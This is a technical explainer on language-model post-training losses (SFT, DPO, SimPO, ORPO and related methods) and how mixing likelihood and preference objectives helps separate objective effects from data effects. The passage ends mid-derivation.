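# Training losses between likelihood and preference: what they show about objective and data

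## Likelihood training, preference training and the question of cause

A language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After its first training, on large amounts of text, it only continues whatever passage it is given. Developers then train it further so that it answers questions well. This stage is called post-training. Training reduces a number called a loss, and much of post-training uses two kinds. A likelihood loss falls as the model gives a good answer a higher probability, while a preference loss falls as the model ranks a better answer further above a worse one.

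Models trained with likelihood losses often differ from models trained with preference losses in safety, in the variety of their answers and in how much they forget of their earlier abilities. The cause of these differences is harder to establish because the two kinds of training usually use different data as well. Some losses can be adjusted gradually between likelihood and preference, which lets an experimenter change the objective while keeping the data the same.

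### Likelihood training

Write $x$ for a prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for an answer of $T$ tokens. A model $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.36. Such products shrink quickly: an answer of 200 tokens at 0.9 each has a probability below one in a billion. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and the likelihood loss is that sum with its sign reversed:

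$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This quantity is also called negative log-likelihood or cross-entropy, and training with it on example answers is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, except that the prompt tokens do not count (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Each update makes the next token of the good answer more probable, given the good answer so far. The probabilities at each position sum to one, so the total probability of the other tokens must fall. But the data doesn't indicate which of them would have been harmless variations and which would have been serious mistakes.

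### Preference pairs and the losses built on them

A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a judgement about which is better. The better one is the chosen answer, $y_w$ (for "winning"), and the worse one is the rejected answer, $y_l$ (for "losing"). The judge may be a person, another model or an automatic check. Relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, which was part of the motivation for *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023).

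In preference training, the chosen answer only has to be better than the rejected one, so what a model can learn from the pair depends on both answers. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a model may learn only coarse lessons, for example about format or refusal, when the rejected answers are obviously bad, and that labels are noisy when the two answers are too similar.

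The usual statistical account of such judgements is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, called its reward, and that only the gap between scores matters:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$. It is 0.5 when the two answers have equal scores and about 0.88 when $y_w$ scores 2 higher. The model is an approximation. Real preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. Giving each answer a single score cannot reproduce such a cycle.

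Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) turns this account into a loss on the language model itself. Rafailov and colleagues start from an older goal: find the model whose answers have the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before preference training, usually the SFT model. The penalty is a factor $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

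$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows when the trained model favours answers to which the reference model gives little probability. The goal has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

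The term $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Write $\rho^*(y)$ for the logarithm of the ratio between $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Solving for the reward then gives $r(x,y) = \beta\,\rho^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the remainder into the Bradley–Terry formula, with the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, yields the DPO loss for one pair, which training averages over the dataset:

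$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \rho_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The term $\rho_\theta(y)$ is the difference between an answer's log-probability under the model in training and under the reference model. When training begins from the reference model, this term is zero for both answers in a pair, so every pair has the same loss, $\log 2$. Each update then pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The weight on a pair is large when $\rho_\theta$ is higher for the rejected answer, and it shrinks as the chosen answer's lead grows. Because the loss depends only on this lead, it can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less probable, which is called likelihood displacement.

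Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, object that a deployed model generates text without any reference model, so DPO optimises a quantity that plays no part in generation. After DPO, they found, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. Their alternative, Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), scores answers by that average directly:

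$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\gamma > 0$ is the target margin by which the chosen answer should lead. Suppose a chosen answer of 100 tokens averages −0.8 per token and a rejected answer of 50 tokens averages −1.0. Plain sums of −80 and −50 would rank the rejected answer first because it is shorter, but the averages put the chosen answer ahead by 0.2. With $\beta = 2$ that lead becomes 0.4, still short of a margin of 1, so the pair keeps a large weight in training. In this loss $\beta$ only scales the difference, whereas in DPO it also sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from a reference model.

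### Why a difference between two models is hard to credit

The SimPO experiments show how loss and data change together. In one setup, Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B by likelihood on UltraChat, a set of conversations, to produce an SFT model. They then trained that model with several preference losses on UltraFeedback, a set of rated answers. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against its own, with a correction for length, the SFT model won 8.4% of comparisons, the DPO model 15.1% and the SimPO model 21.5%. The DPO and SimPO models had the same starting point and were trained on the same pairs, so the gap between them is a comparison of the two losses. The gap between SFT and DPO also reflects a second dataset and a second round of training. Isolating the effect of the loss would require a model trained by likelihood in the second round, on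 the chosen answers from UltraFeedback.

One reason such controls are uncommon is that a preference algorithm determines what type of data it can use, which makes clean comparisons across methods difficult. *Fixing It in Post* (2025), a comparison of post-training datasets, concentrates on SFT partly for this reason. Raheja and Pochhi treat the preference model, the regularisation (the control on movement away from a reference) and the data distribution as three independent choices, which they are in principle. In practice the method limits the data, because a likelihood run needs good answers, a DPO run needs pairs, and a reinforcement learning run needs prompts and a way to score the model's outputs.

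That last case also involves where the answers come from. On-policy data are answers sampled from the model in training, rather than taken from a fixed set written by people or other models. Lambert notes that work on preference tuning uses the term more loosely, to include answers from the checkpoint at which preference training began. Whether data are on-policy in the stricter sense matters for forgetting. In reinforcement learning, a model samples answers, receives scores for them and shifts probability towards those that scored well. Models trained this way forget less than models trained by SFT, and the objective is one possible explanation.

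In two 2025 studies, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than likelihood training largely because of its data, not its objective. Reinforcement learning trains on answers sampled from the current model (on-policy data), and it also pushes down bad answers. *RL's Razor* (2025) separates these two features by comparing four algorithms on a science question-answering task, one for each combination of on-policy or fixed data with or without negative examples. For fixed data with negative examples, it used the SimPO loss, with the SFT answers as chosen and an external model's wrong answers as rejected. The on-policy methods retained more, and the negative examples were not the critical factor. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also traces the advantage to on-policy data, after considering KL regularisation and the way reinforcement learning normalises its scores. Likelihood training on answers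 regenerated at every epoch (one pass through the training prompts) substantially reduced forgetting, while answers drawn only from the initial model did not suffice.

### Objective effects, data effects and interactions

Let $M(L, D)$ be some measured property, such as the rate of harmful answers, after training the same starting model with loss $L$ on data $D$.

- The property comes from the objective if it changes with $L$ while $D$ stays fixed, and does so across datasets.
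- It comes from the data if it changes with $D$ under every loss.
- It comes from their interaction if the effect of the loss depends on the dataset, so that $[M(L_1,D_1) - M(L_2,D_1)] - [M(L_1,D_2) - M(L_2,D_2)]$ is not zero.

Suppose likelihood training produces 10% harmful answers on one dataset and 20% on another, while preference training produces 6% and 16%. Changing the loss then makes a difference of four percentage points on either dataset, and changing the dataset makes a difference of ten points under either loss, so the two effects add. If preference training instead produced 6% and 24%, it would help on one dataset and hurt on the other, and neither loss would be safer in general. Telling these cases apart requires a crossed design, which combines each of at least two losses with each of at least two datasets.

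Comparing losses on one dataset doesn't show whether their ranking would hold on other data. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) reports such a comparison for code infilling, where a model fills a gap inside a program. SFT on the chosen answers alone came within one point of the exact-match accuracy of ORPO, a loss that adds a preference term to the likelihood loss. DPO collapsed on the same pairs. The paper explains these results by the data and the task. The training examples had been curated for difficulty, so the chosen answers already contained most of what a model could learn from the pairs. A good infill also has to stop at the end of the gap, which likelihood training on short, correct answers teaches directly. If that explanation is right, the ranking of the three losses depends on the data and the task, and there is little reason to expect the same ranking in open-ended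 chat.

*Fixing It in Post* makes the reverse swap, changing the data under more than one loss. Its TuluTalk mixture beat the Tulu and SmolTalk mixtures under SFT, and the ranking held after a further stage of DPO, as a data effect would predict. This is weaker evidence than a crossed design would give, because the mixtures were introduced in the SFT stage in both cases and DPO only followed. Lambert likewise advises practitioners to change the data before the loss, because data usually matter more than small algorithmic differences. But that advice concerns DPO and its close relatives, which differ less from one another than preference training differs from likelihood training.

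### What a graded loss can show

A graded loss has an adjustable setting between likelihood and preference training, such as a mixing weight $\tau$ that gives the share of the preference loss, from 0 for pure likelihood to 1 for pure preference. A sweep is a set of runs that differ only in this setting. Runs at the two endpoints give two points on a curve but don't show its shape. A smooth trend would suggest that each increase in the preference share has an effect. A threshold would suggest that a small share has either no effect or the full effect. If the curve peaks in the middle, the endpoints could have the same value, and comparing only them would miss the effect entirely.

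In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless tasks with six objectives, then tried to break their safeguards with adversarial prompts. At large training budgets, successful attacks rose most steeply under SFT and DPO, while ORPO, which combines a likelihood term with a preference term, had the lowest rate. Testing only SFT and DPO would have suggested that the choice between likelihood and preference hardly matters for robustness. A single mixture cannot show at what weighting the improvement begins, which would require a sweep. The objectives looked alike at 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens and separated clearly only at 200,000 to 400,000, so a null result from a short run is weak evidence.

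A sweep also removes many incidental differences, since all runs can share their code, starting model and order of examples. But $\tau$ does not directly measure how much each loss affects the parameters. At the first step of DPO, the gradient for each pair carries a factor of $\beta/2$, which is 0.05 for $\beta = 0.1$, while the likelihood gradient carries a factor of 1 if both losses sum over tokens. A mixture with $\tau = 0.5$ can therefore affect the parameters mostly through likelihood training. A threshold value of $\tau$ means little without the other settings.

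### Rejected answers enter through only one loss

The main difficulty, which no choice of scale removes, is that moving from likelihood towards preference changes both the objective and how much of the data the model uses. At $\tau = 0$, the loss uses only the chosen answers, so deleting every rejected answer from the file would not change the run. At any higher setting, the rejected answers affect the updates. If behaviour shifts as soon as $\tau$ rises above zero, the cause may be the ranking form of the loss or simply the addition of examples of what to avoid.

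In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer and colleagues describe the data as fixed across objectives, but they included unsafe responses as rejected answers for DPO and ORPO, and plain SFT did not see these. This extra information may partly explain ORPO's robustness, and the paper suggests that the contrast between safe and unsafe answers contributed. Exposure to unsafe answers cannot fully explain the result, though, because DPO also used them and was still among the most vulnerable.

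DPO also uses a reference model, which likelihood training does not. As Zhao stresses, both the rejected response and the reference correction are part of DPO's training signal, and the reference model is itself a product of earlier data. SimPO needs no reference model but still uses the rejected response.

Some comparisons separate the effect of the objective from that of the data better than others. Runs at $\tau = 0.2$ and $\tau = 0.8$ use the same answers but weight them differently, so a change between them is better evidence for an objective effect than a change between $\tau = 0$ and any other value. An experimenter can also measure the contribution of the rejected answers directly by replacing them while keeping the loss and the chosen answers fixed. There is room to vary them. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models, took chosen answers from a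 model with 32 billion parameters and rejected answers from one with 0.6 billion. Another option is to include bad answers in likelihood training, with a label in the prompt that marks them as bad.

Even pure likelihood training may include preference information, because somebody selected the chosen answers, often by comparing them with worse ones. In the infilling experiment of *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, that selection seems to have provided most of the benefit of the explicit comparison.

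## Ways to build a loss that moves between the two

The most common way to build a loss that moves between likelihood and preference is to add the two losses together with adjustable weights. An experimenter can also start from a preference loss and reduce the weight on the rejected answer until only the chosen answer affects the loss. The two are also linked algebraically, since a preference loss becomes a likelihood loss when the chosen answer is compared with every other possible answer.

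### The push on each answer

These constructions look different on paper, so it helps to compare what they do to the two answers in a pair. Write $z_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and $z_l = \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ for the two log-probabilities. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, point out that if a loss depends on the model only through these two numbers, each training step moves the parameters in the direction

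$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = d_w \nabla_\theta z_w - d_l \nabla_\theta z_l, \qquad d_w = -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_w}, \quad d_l = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_l}$$

The vectors $\nabla_\theta z_w$ and $\nabla_\theta z_l$ depend on the model and the pair. The choice of loss affects only $d_w$, the upward push on the chosen answer, and $d_l$, the downward push on the rejected one. (A push is not an outcome. The two answers share parameters, so lowering one can drag the other down with it.)

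Likelihood training has $d_w = 1$ and $d_l = 0$. In DPO, $d_w$ and $d_l$ both equal $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta[\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)])$, so the ratio $d_l/d_w$ is always 1. In SimPO the ratio is $|y_w|/|y_l|$, because the loss divides each answer's log-probability by its length. A setting can take a loss all the way to likelihood training only if it brings $d_l/d_w$ to zero for every pair while keeping $d_w$ positive.

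### Weighted sums

The simplest graded loss uses the mixing weight directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_\tau = (1-\tau)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{likelihood}} + \tau\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}}$$

Many papers instead write preference + $\lambda$ × likelihood. Dividing that sum by $1+\lambda$ turns it into the form above, with

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the loss is pure preference, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is an even mix. It approaches pure likelihood as $\lambda$ grows, but no finite $\lambda$ reaches it. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ also shrinks the whole gradient by that factor. Under plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to lowering the learning rate. Optimisers such as Adam partly cancel the effect because they rescale each update by the recent size of the gradient. A sweep over $\lambda$ at a fixed learning rate may therefore change the step size as well as the mix.

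An early member of this family is SLiC-HF, a method that Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, tested on summaries of Reddit posts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC-HF}} = \max(0,\ \delta - z_w + z_l) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)$$

The first term is a hinge loss. It is positive until the chosen answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected answer's by the margin $\delta$, and zero after that. The second is a likelihood loss on a target text $y_{\text{ref}}$. It is meant to keep the model close to the SFT model, as a KL penalty would, without holding a second copy of the weights in memory.

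Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) replaces the hinge with the smooth logistic loss and always uses the chosen answer as the likelihood target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta[z_w - z_l]\big) - \lambda z_w$$

DPO plus a likelihood term has the same form but uses $\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)$, the lead relative to the reference model, instead of $z_w - z_l$. In both losses, the likelihood term adds $\lambda$ to $d_w$ and does not change $d_l$. In CPO, $d_l = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta[z_w - z_l])$ and $d_w = d_l + \lambda$.

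ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) compares odds rather than probabilities. Let $p(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$, the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. As Meng and colleagues write it, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)} - \log \frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right)$$

In ORPO, $\lambda$ multiplies the preference term, so $\tau = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$ and $\lambda = 0$ is pure likelihood. When Meng and colleagues tuned SLiC-HF and ORPO, they tried $\lambda = 0.1$ for both, which corresponds to $\tau = 0.91$ in SLiC-HF and $\tau = 0.09$ in ORPO.

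### Why equal weights are not equal mixtures

Even after everything is converted to $\tau$, its values aren't comparable across papers, because the relative size of the two gradients also depends on the loss and the pair. The gradients are already unequal at the first step of DPO. In a constructed example, two answers have 100 tokens each, and their average log-probabilities per token are −0.8 and −1.0. The table gives $d_l/d_w$ for four losses, all at $\tau = 0.5$, first with the more probable answer as the chosen one and then with the labels swapped. The margin $\delta$ is 1, $\beta$ is 0.1 where it applies, and the likelihood target is always the chosen answer.

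| Loss at τ = 0.5 | Chosen answer more probable | Chosen answer less probable |
|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | 0 | 0.50 |
| CPO | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| DPO plus likelihood, first step | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ORPO | 0.38 | 0.55 |

In the first column, SLiC-HF trains on likelihood alone, because the chosen answer's lead of 20 in total log-probability turns the hinge off. ORPO still pushes the rejected answer down more than a third as hard as it pushes the chosen one up. For any pair, the CPO ratio is at most $\beta/(\beta+\lambda)$, which is about 0.09 here.

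The ratio also changes during a run. As the margin between chosen and rejected answers grows, the preference gradient shrinks in SLiC-HF, CPO and DPO, while the likelihood term keeps its full weight. A run with constant $\tau$ therefore moves towards likelihood training.

Length normalisation also makes $\lambda$ harder to interpret. A likelihood term summed over a 100-token answer has 100 times the gradient of the same term averaged over tokens, and papers aren't always explicit about which they use. In the version of RRHF (another hinge method) that Meng and colleagues give, the preference term uses averages and the likelihood term uses a sum, so even $\lambda = 1$ leaves the likelihood term dominant for long answers. Chen and colleagues write the same method with sums for both terms.

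Finally, the likelihood term may train on a different text. In SLiC-HF, $y_{\text{ref}}$ can be the human-written summary from the SFT data or the best of several summaries sampled from the SFT model. With the human-written summary, the two terms use different datasets, so changing $\lambda$ changes the balance of data as well as objectives. The choice of target made little difference. When a ranking model labelled the pairs, the same model ranked the trained model's summaries above human references 86.2% of the time with human-written targets and 85.5% with the best samples.

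The second of those runs has a fairly close likelihood control. Zhao and colleagues also trained the SFT model by likelihood alone on the best of eight samples, and its win rate was 65.4%. Adding the hinge term while keeping the same likelihood target raised the win rate by about 20 points. Some of this gain may come from how the summaries were judged, since the ranking model that judged them had also labelled the pairs, and the SLiC-HF summaries were a third longer. But human raters also favoured SLiC-HF in a four-way comparison, picking its summary as best 73% of the time and the likelihood-only one 5% of the time. As usual in such comparisons, only the preference run used the rejected samples.

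### What the likelihood term is for

People usually add a likelihood term to a preference loss to keep training from damaging the model. Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately with several methods on the same preference pairs, then measured accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths problems. The starting model scored 68.7%. DPO and SimPO, which have no likelihood term, reduced this to 49.8% and 50.7%, while SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO, which have one, kept it between 64.6% and 67.4%.

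These losses differ in other ways too, so better evidence comes from adding an SFT term to a single loss. On a later version of the pairs, adding the term to SimPO raised its score from 55.7% to 64.1% but lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 63.9% to 60.5%.

I would not conclude that every likelihood term protects mathematical ability. RRHF includes one, but training a Mistral-7B base model with RRHF reduced its GSM8K accuracy from 28.1% to 4.8%.

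### From SimPO to likelihood

The weighted sum joins two separate losses. It is also possible to walk from SimPO to a likelihood loss by changing the settings of a single formula, in two stages. Write the lead in average log-probability as

$$R_\theta = \frac{z_w}{|y_w|} - \frac{z_l}{|y_l|}$$

The SimPO loss for one pair is then $-\log\sigma(\beta R_\theta - \gamma)$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(\gamma - \beta R_\theta)\,\nabla_\theta R_\theta$$

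The factor $\sigma(\gamma - \beta R_\theta)$ sets the weight of each pair. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, a pair with $R_\theta = 0.2$ gets a weight of 0.65, and a badly ordered pair with $R_\theta = -1$ gets 0.95. If $\beta$ drops to 0.1 and the margin $\gamma$ stays the same, the weights become 0.73 and 0.75, so the two pairs count almost equally.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, make this precise. The slope of $\sigma$ is never more than 1/4, so each weight differs from $\sigma(\gamma)$ by at most $\beta|R_\theta|/4$. As $\beta$ goes to zero with $\gamma$ fixed, every pair gets the same weight and

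$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} \approx -\beta\,\sigma(\gamma)\,\nabla_\theta R_\theta$$

This is proportional to the gradient of a plain difference of per-token log-probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{symm}} = -\frac{z_w}{|y_w|} + \frac{z_l}{|y_l|}$$

The gradient vanishes as $\beta$ goes to zero, so the learning rate has to grow as $1/\beta$ to keep the steps the same size. Xu and colleagues did something similar in their DPO runs, pairing $\beta$ values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with learning rates of $10^{-6}$, $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-8}$, respectively, to match initial step sizes.

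The margin is held fixed only for convenience. If $\gamma$ shrinks in proportion to $\beta$, the common weight tends to 1/2 instead of $\sigma(\gamma)$, and the direction of the update is unchanged. DPO has a similar limit, with summed log-probabilities instead of averages. The reference model drops out of the gradient in this limit because it affects only the weights on the pairs.

The result holds for a single update with $R_\theta$ bounded, but over a long run the two losses can train the model differently. For any positive $\beta$, SimPO stops training on a pair once the preferred answer's lead is large enough. The difference loss keeps training on that pair, and it has no minimum because the rejected answer's log-probability can fall without limit.

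So far the rejected answer has kept its full weight, and the loss is still a preference loss. The second stage reduces that weight. The loss that Xu and colleagues call REDI (Reinforcement Distillation) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REDI}} = -\frac{z_w}{|y_w|} + \alpha\,\frac{z_l}{|y_l|}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

At $\alpha = 1$ it is the plain difference. At $\alpha = 0$ the rejected answer disappears and what remains is length-normalised likelihood. In between, a little rearrangement gives

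$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REDI}} = (1-\alpha)\left(-\frac{z_w}{|y_w|}\right) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{symm}}$$

This is also a weighted sum, in which the rejected-answer weight $\alpha$ and the mixing weight $\tau$ are the same number. For answers of equal length, $d_l/d_w$ equals $\alpha$ for every pair throughout training. None of the weighted sums in the table has this property, and it makes $\alpha$ much easier to interpret in a sweep.

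The value of $\alpha$ also determines how much the model learns from text that the two answers share. Suppose both answers have 100 tokens and begin with the same 60. At $\alpha = 1$, the two answers' gradients on those 60 tokens cancel exactly, so the model learns only from the tokens after them. At $\alpha = 0.5$, half of the likelihood gradient on the shared opening remains. This could matter a good deal for reasoning problems, where a wrong solution may be correct for most of its length.

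The endpoint is close to ordinary SFT but not identical, because length normalisation gives every answer the same total weight, whereas the summed loss gives a 1,000-token answer ten times as many terms as a 100-token one. Xu and colleagues first trained on about 78,000 correct solutions with the summed loss, then applied the length-normalised REDI loss to about 53,000 pairs from the same source, where $\alpha = 0.8$ worked best. Like the SFT model in the SimPO experiments, the first-stage model therefore can't replace a second-stage likelihood run, which here would be the run at $\alpha = 0$.

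### Likelihood as a comparison with everything

Under some simplifying conditions the preference loss contains the likelihood loss. Set $\beta = 1$ and drop the reference model, the length normalisation and the margin. Writing $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ for the probabilities of the two answers, the pair loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma(\log \pi_w - \log \pi_l) = -\log \frac{\pi_w}{\pi_w + \pi_l} = -\log \pi_w + \log(\pi_w + \pi_l)$$

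The fraction is the probability that the model produces the chosen answer, given that it produces one of the two. Preference training in this form is therefore likelihood training restricted to those two answers.

In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) justify this stripped-down form by deriving it from the goal of maximising expected reward plus a bonus for entropy (the spread of the model's answers). The same steps that lead to DPO give a pair loss with no reference model, in which the weight on the entropy bonus serves as $\beta$. SimPO's length normalisation and margin don't follow from the derivation, and Çağatan and Akgün describe them as practical additions.

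Mixing the pair loss with likelihood now takes a simple form, because both contain $-\log \pi_w$:

$$\mathcal{L}_\tau = -\log \pi_w + \tau \log(\pi_w + \pi_l)$$

Another way to move between the preference loss and the likelihood loss is to replace the pair with any comparison set $C$ that includes the chosen answer, which gives the loss $-\log \pi_w + \log \sum_{y \in C} \pi(y)$. If $C$ contains every possible answer, the probabilities sum to one, so the second term is $\log 1 = 0$ and only the likelihood loss remains. In this sense, likelihood training treats every other answer as rejected.

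No one can list every possible answer, but the same thing happens at each token, where the likelihood loss compares the correct token with the model's whole vocabulary. If $\beta$ differs from 1 or the loss uses length normalisation, the terms in the sum are no longer probabilities that add up to one, so the full comparison set no longer gives ordinary likelihood.

Here is an example, again constructed for illustration. The model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.2 and the rejected answer 0.1, and the remaining 0.7 lies elsewhere. The derivatives treat the two log-probabilities as free to vary separately:

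$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_\tau}{\partial \log \pi_w} = -1 + \tau\,\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_w + \pi_l}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_\tau}{\partial \log \pi_l} = \tau\,\frac{\pi_l}{\pi_w + \pi_l}$$

| τ | Loss | Derivative for chosen | Derivative for rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.609 | −1.000 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.007 | −0.667 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.405 | −0.333 | 0.333 |

A negative derivative means that training pushes the answer up. The loss falls from 1.609 to 0.405 at $\tau = 1$ because the same model is measured by an easier test. Loss values from different points in a sweep therefore can't be compared.

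As $\tau$ rises, the push on the chosen answer weakens and the push on the rejected answer grows. The ratio of the rejected push to the chosen push is not linear in $\tau$. It is 0.25 halfway through the range of $\tau$ and 0.5 at $\tau = 0.75$, so runs spaced evenly in $\tau$ will be spaced unevenly in this ratio.

The two derivatives always sum to $-(1-\tau)$, so they cancel at $\tau = 1$. If both answers become ten times less probable, falling to 0.02 and 0.01, the preference loss stays at 0.405 while the likelihood loss rises from 1.609 to 3.912. The combined loss therefore penalises likelihood displacement of this kind only when $\tau$ is below 1.

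It is also worth asking what happens to the other 0.7. Treat it as a single third answer, and suppose the model computes the three probabilities from three scores, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. One step of gradient descent then changes the scores in these proportions:

| τ | Chosen | Rejected | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.800 | −0.100 | −0.700 |
| 0.5 | +0.567 | −0.217 | −0.350 |
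| 1 | +0.333 | −0.333 | 0 |

Likelihood training lowers the probability of every alternative, including the rejected answer, in proportion to its current value. The preference loss takes the whole reduction from the rejected answer. Which is more useful depends on the data. Likelihood training suppresses the answers that make up the 0.7 without anyone having labelled them, which helps if they are mostly bad but hurts if they are good answers that the dataset happens not to include.

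The toy form is impractical for real answers, which are much longer. For the pair of 100-token answers above, the total log-probabilities are −80 and −100. When the more probable answer is the chosen one, the pair loss with $\beta = 1$ is about two billionths, so the pair has almost no effect on training. Using a small $\beta$, or averaging over tokens as SimPO does, lets such pairs continue to contribute.

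### Settings that stay among preference losses

Several other methods have an adjustable parameter, often also called $\alpha$, but no value of it gives likelihood training. Sweeping one of these parameters can reveal something about the design of preference losses, but it can't show what changes between likelihood and preference.

AlphaDPO, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *α-DPO*, propose, starts from SimPO and gives each pair its own margin:

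$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta R_\theta - \text{sg}[\gamma + \alpha M^*]\big)$$

Here $M^*$ measures how much further the model separates the pair than the reference model does, rescaled to have mean zero and unit variance over the training data. At $\alpha = 0$ this is SimPO, and larger values give the reference model more influence. The stop-gradient operator sg holds the margin constant when gradients are computed, so $\alpha$ changes only how much each pair counts, and $d_l/d_w$ stays at $|y_w|/|y_l|$ throughout.

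Setting $\alpha = 1$ does not recover DPO either, even though the method brings back DPO's reference model. The method gives a larger margin to a pair that the model has already separated well, which increases the pair's weight, whereas in DPO the same separation reduces it.

AlphaPO changes the shape of the reward instead. Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, replace SimPO's reward, $\beta \log p(y)$, with

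$$r_\alpha(y) = \beta\,\frac{1 - p(y)^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

where $p(y)$ is again the geometric mean of the token probabilities. As $\alpha$ goes to 0 this becomes the logarithm, and hence SimPO. At $\alpha = -1$ the reward is linear in $p(y)$, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is linear in $1/p(y)$. The aim is to control likelihood displacement, and Gupta and colleagues report relative gains of 7 to 10% over SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 for two instruction-tuned models.

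This $\alpha$ does change the balance of the pushes. For answers of equal length, $d_l/d_w$ is $(p(y_w)/p(y_l))^\alpha$. With average log-probabilities of −0.8 for the chosen answer and −1.0 for the rejected one, the ratio falls from 1.22 at $\alpha = 1$ to 0.82 at $\alpha = -1$. If the rejected answer is more probable, the same change in $\alpha$ raises the ratio, and no value of $\alpha$ removes the rejected answer's influence on the loss for every pair.

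*SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses the loss $-p(y_w) + p(y_l)$, chosen to avoid tuning because it has no hyperparameters. AlphaPO with $\alpha = -1$ approaches this loss as $\beta$ goes to zero, up to a constant factor in the gradient. The gradient on each answer is proportional to $p(y)$, so it shrinks for a rejected answer as that answer becomes improbable. In REDI it stays constant, and only lowering REDI's $\alpha$ reduces it.

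## What theory predicts along the path

There are two ways to analyse the path from likelihood to preference theoretically. One is to find the model that minimises the loss at each mixing weight, assuming that training reaches the minimum and that the model can give every answer any probability. The other is to follow the probabilities step by step during training. The two approaches give different predictions, and the first predicts very little on most real preference data.

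### The ideal solution for one pair

Suppose many judges compare two answers, A and B, and a share $p$ of them prefer A. The chosen answer in the data is then A with frequency $p$ and B with frequency $1-p$. Write $a$ and $b$ for the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. The likelihood loss on the preferred answers is

$$-p\log a - (1-p)\log b$$

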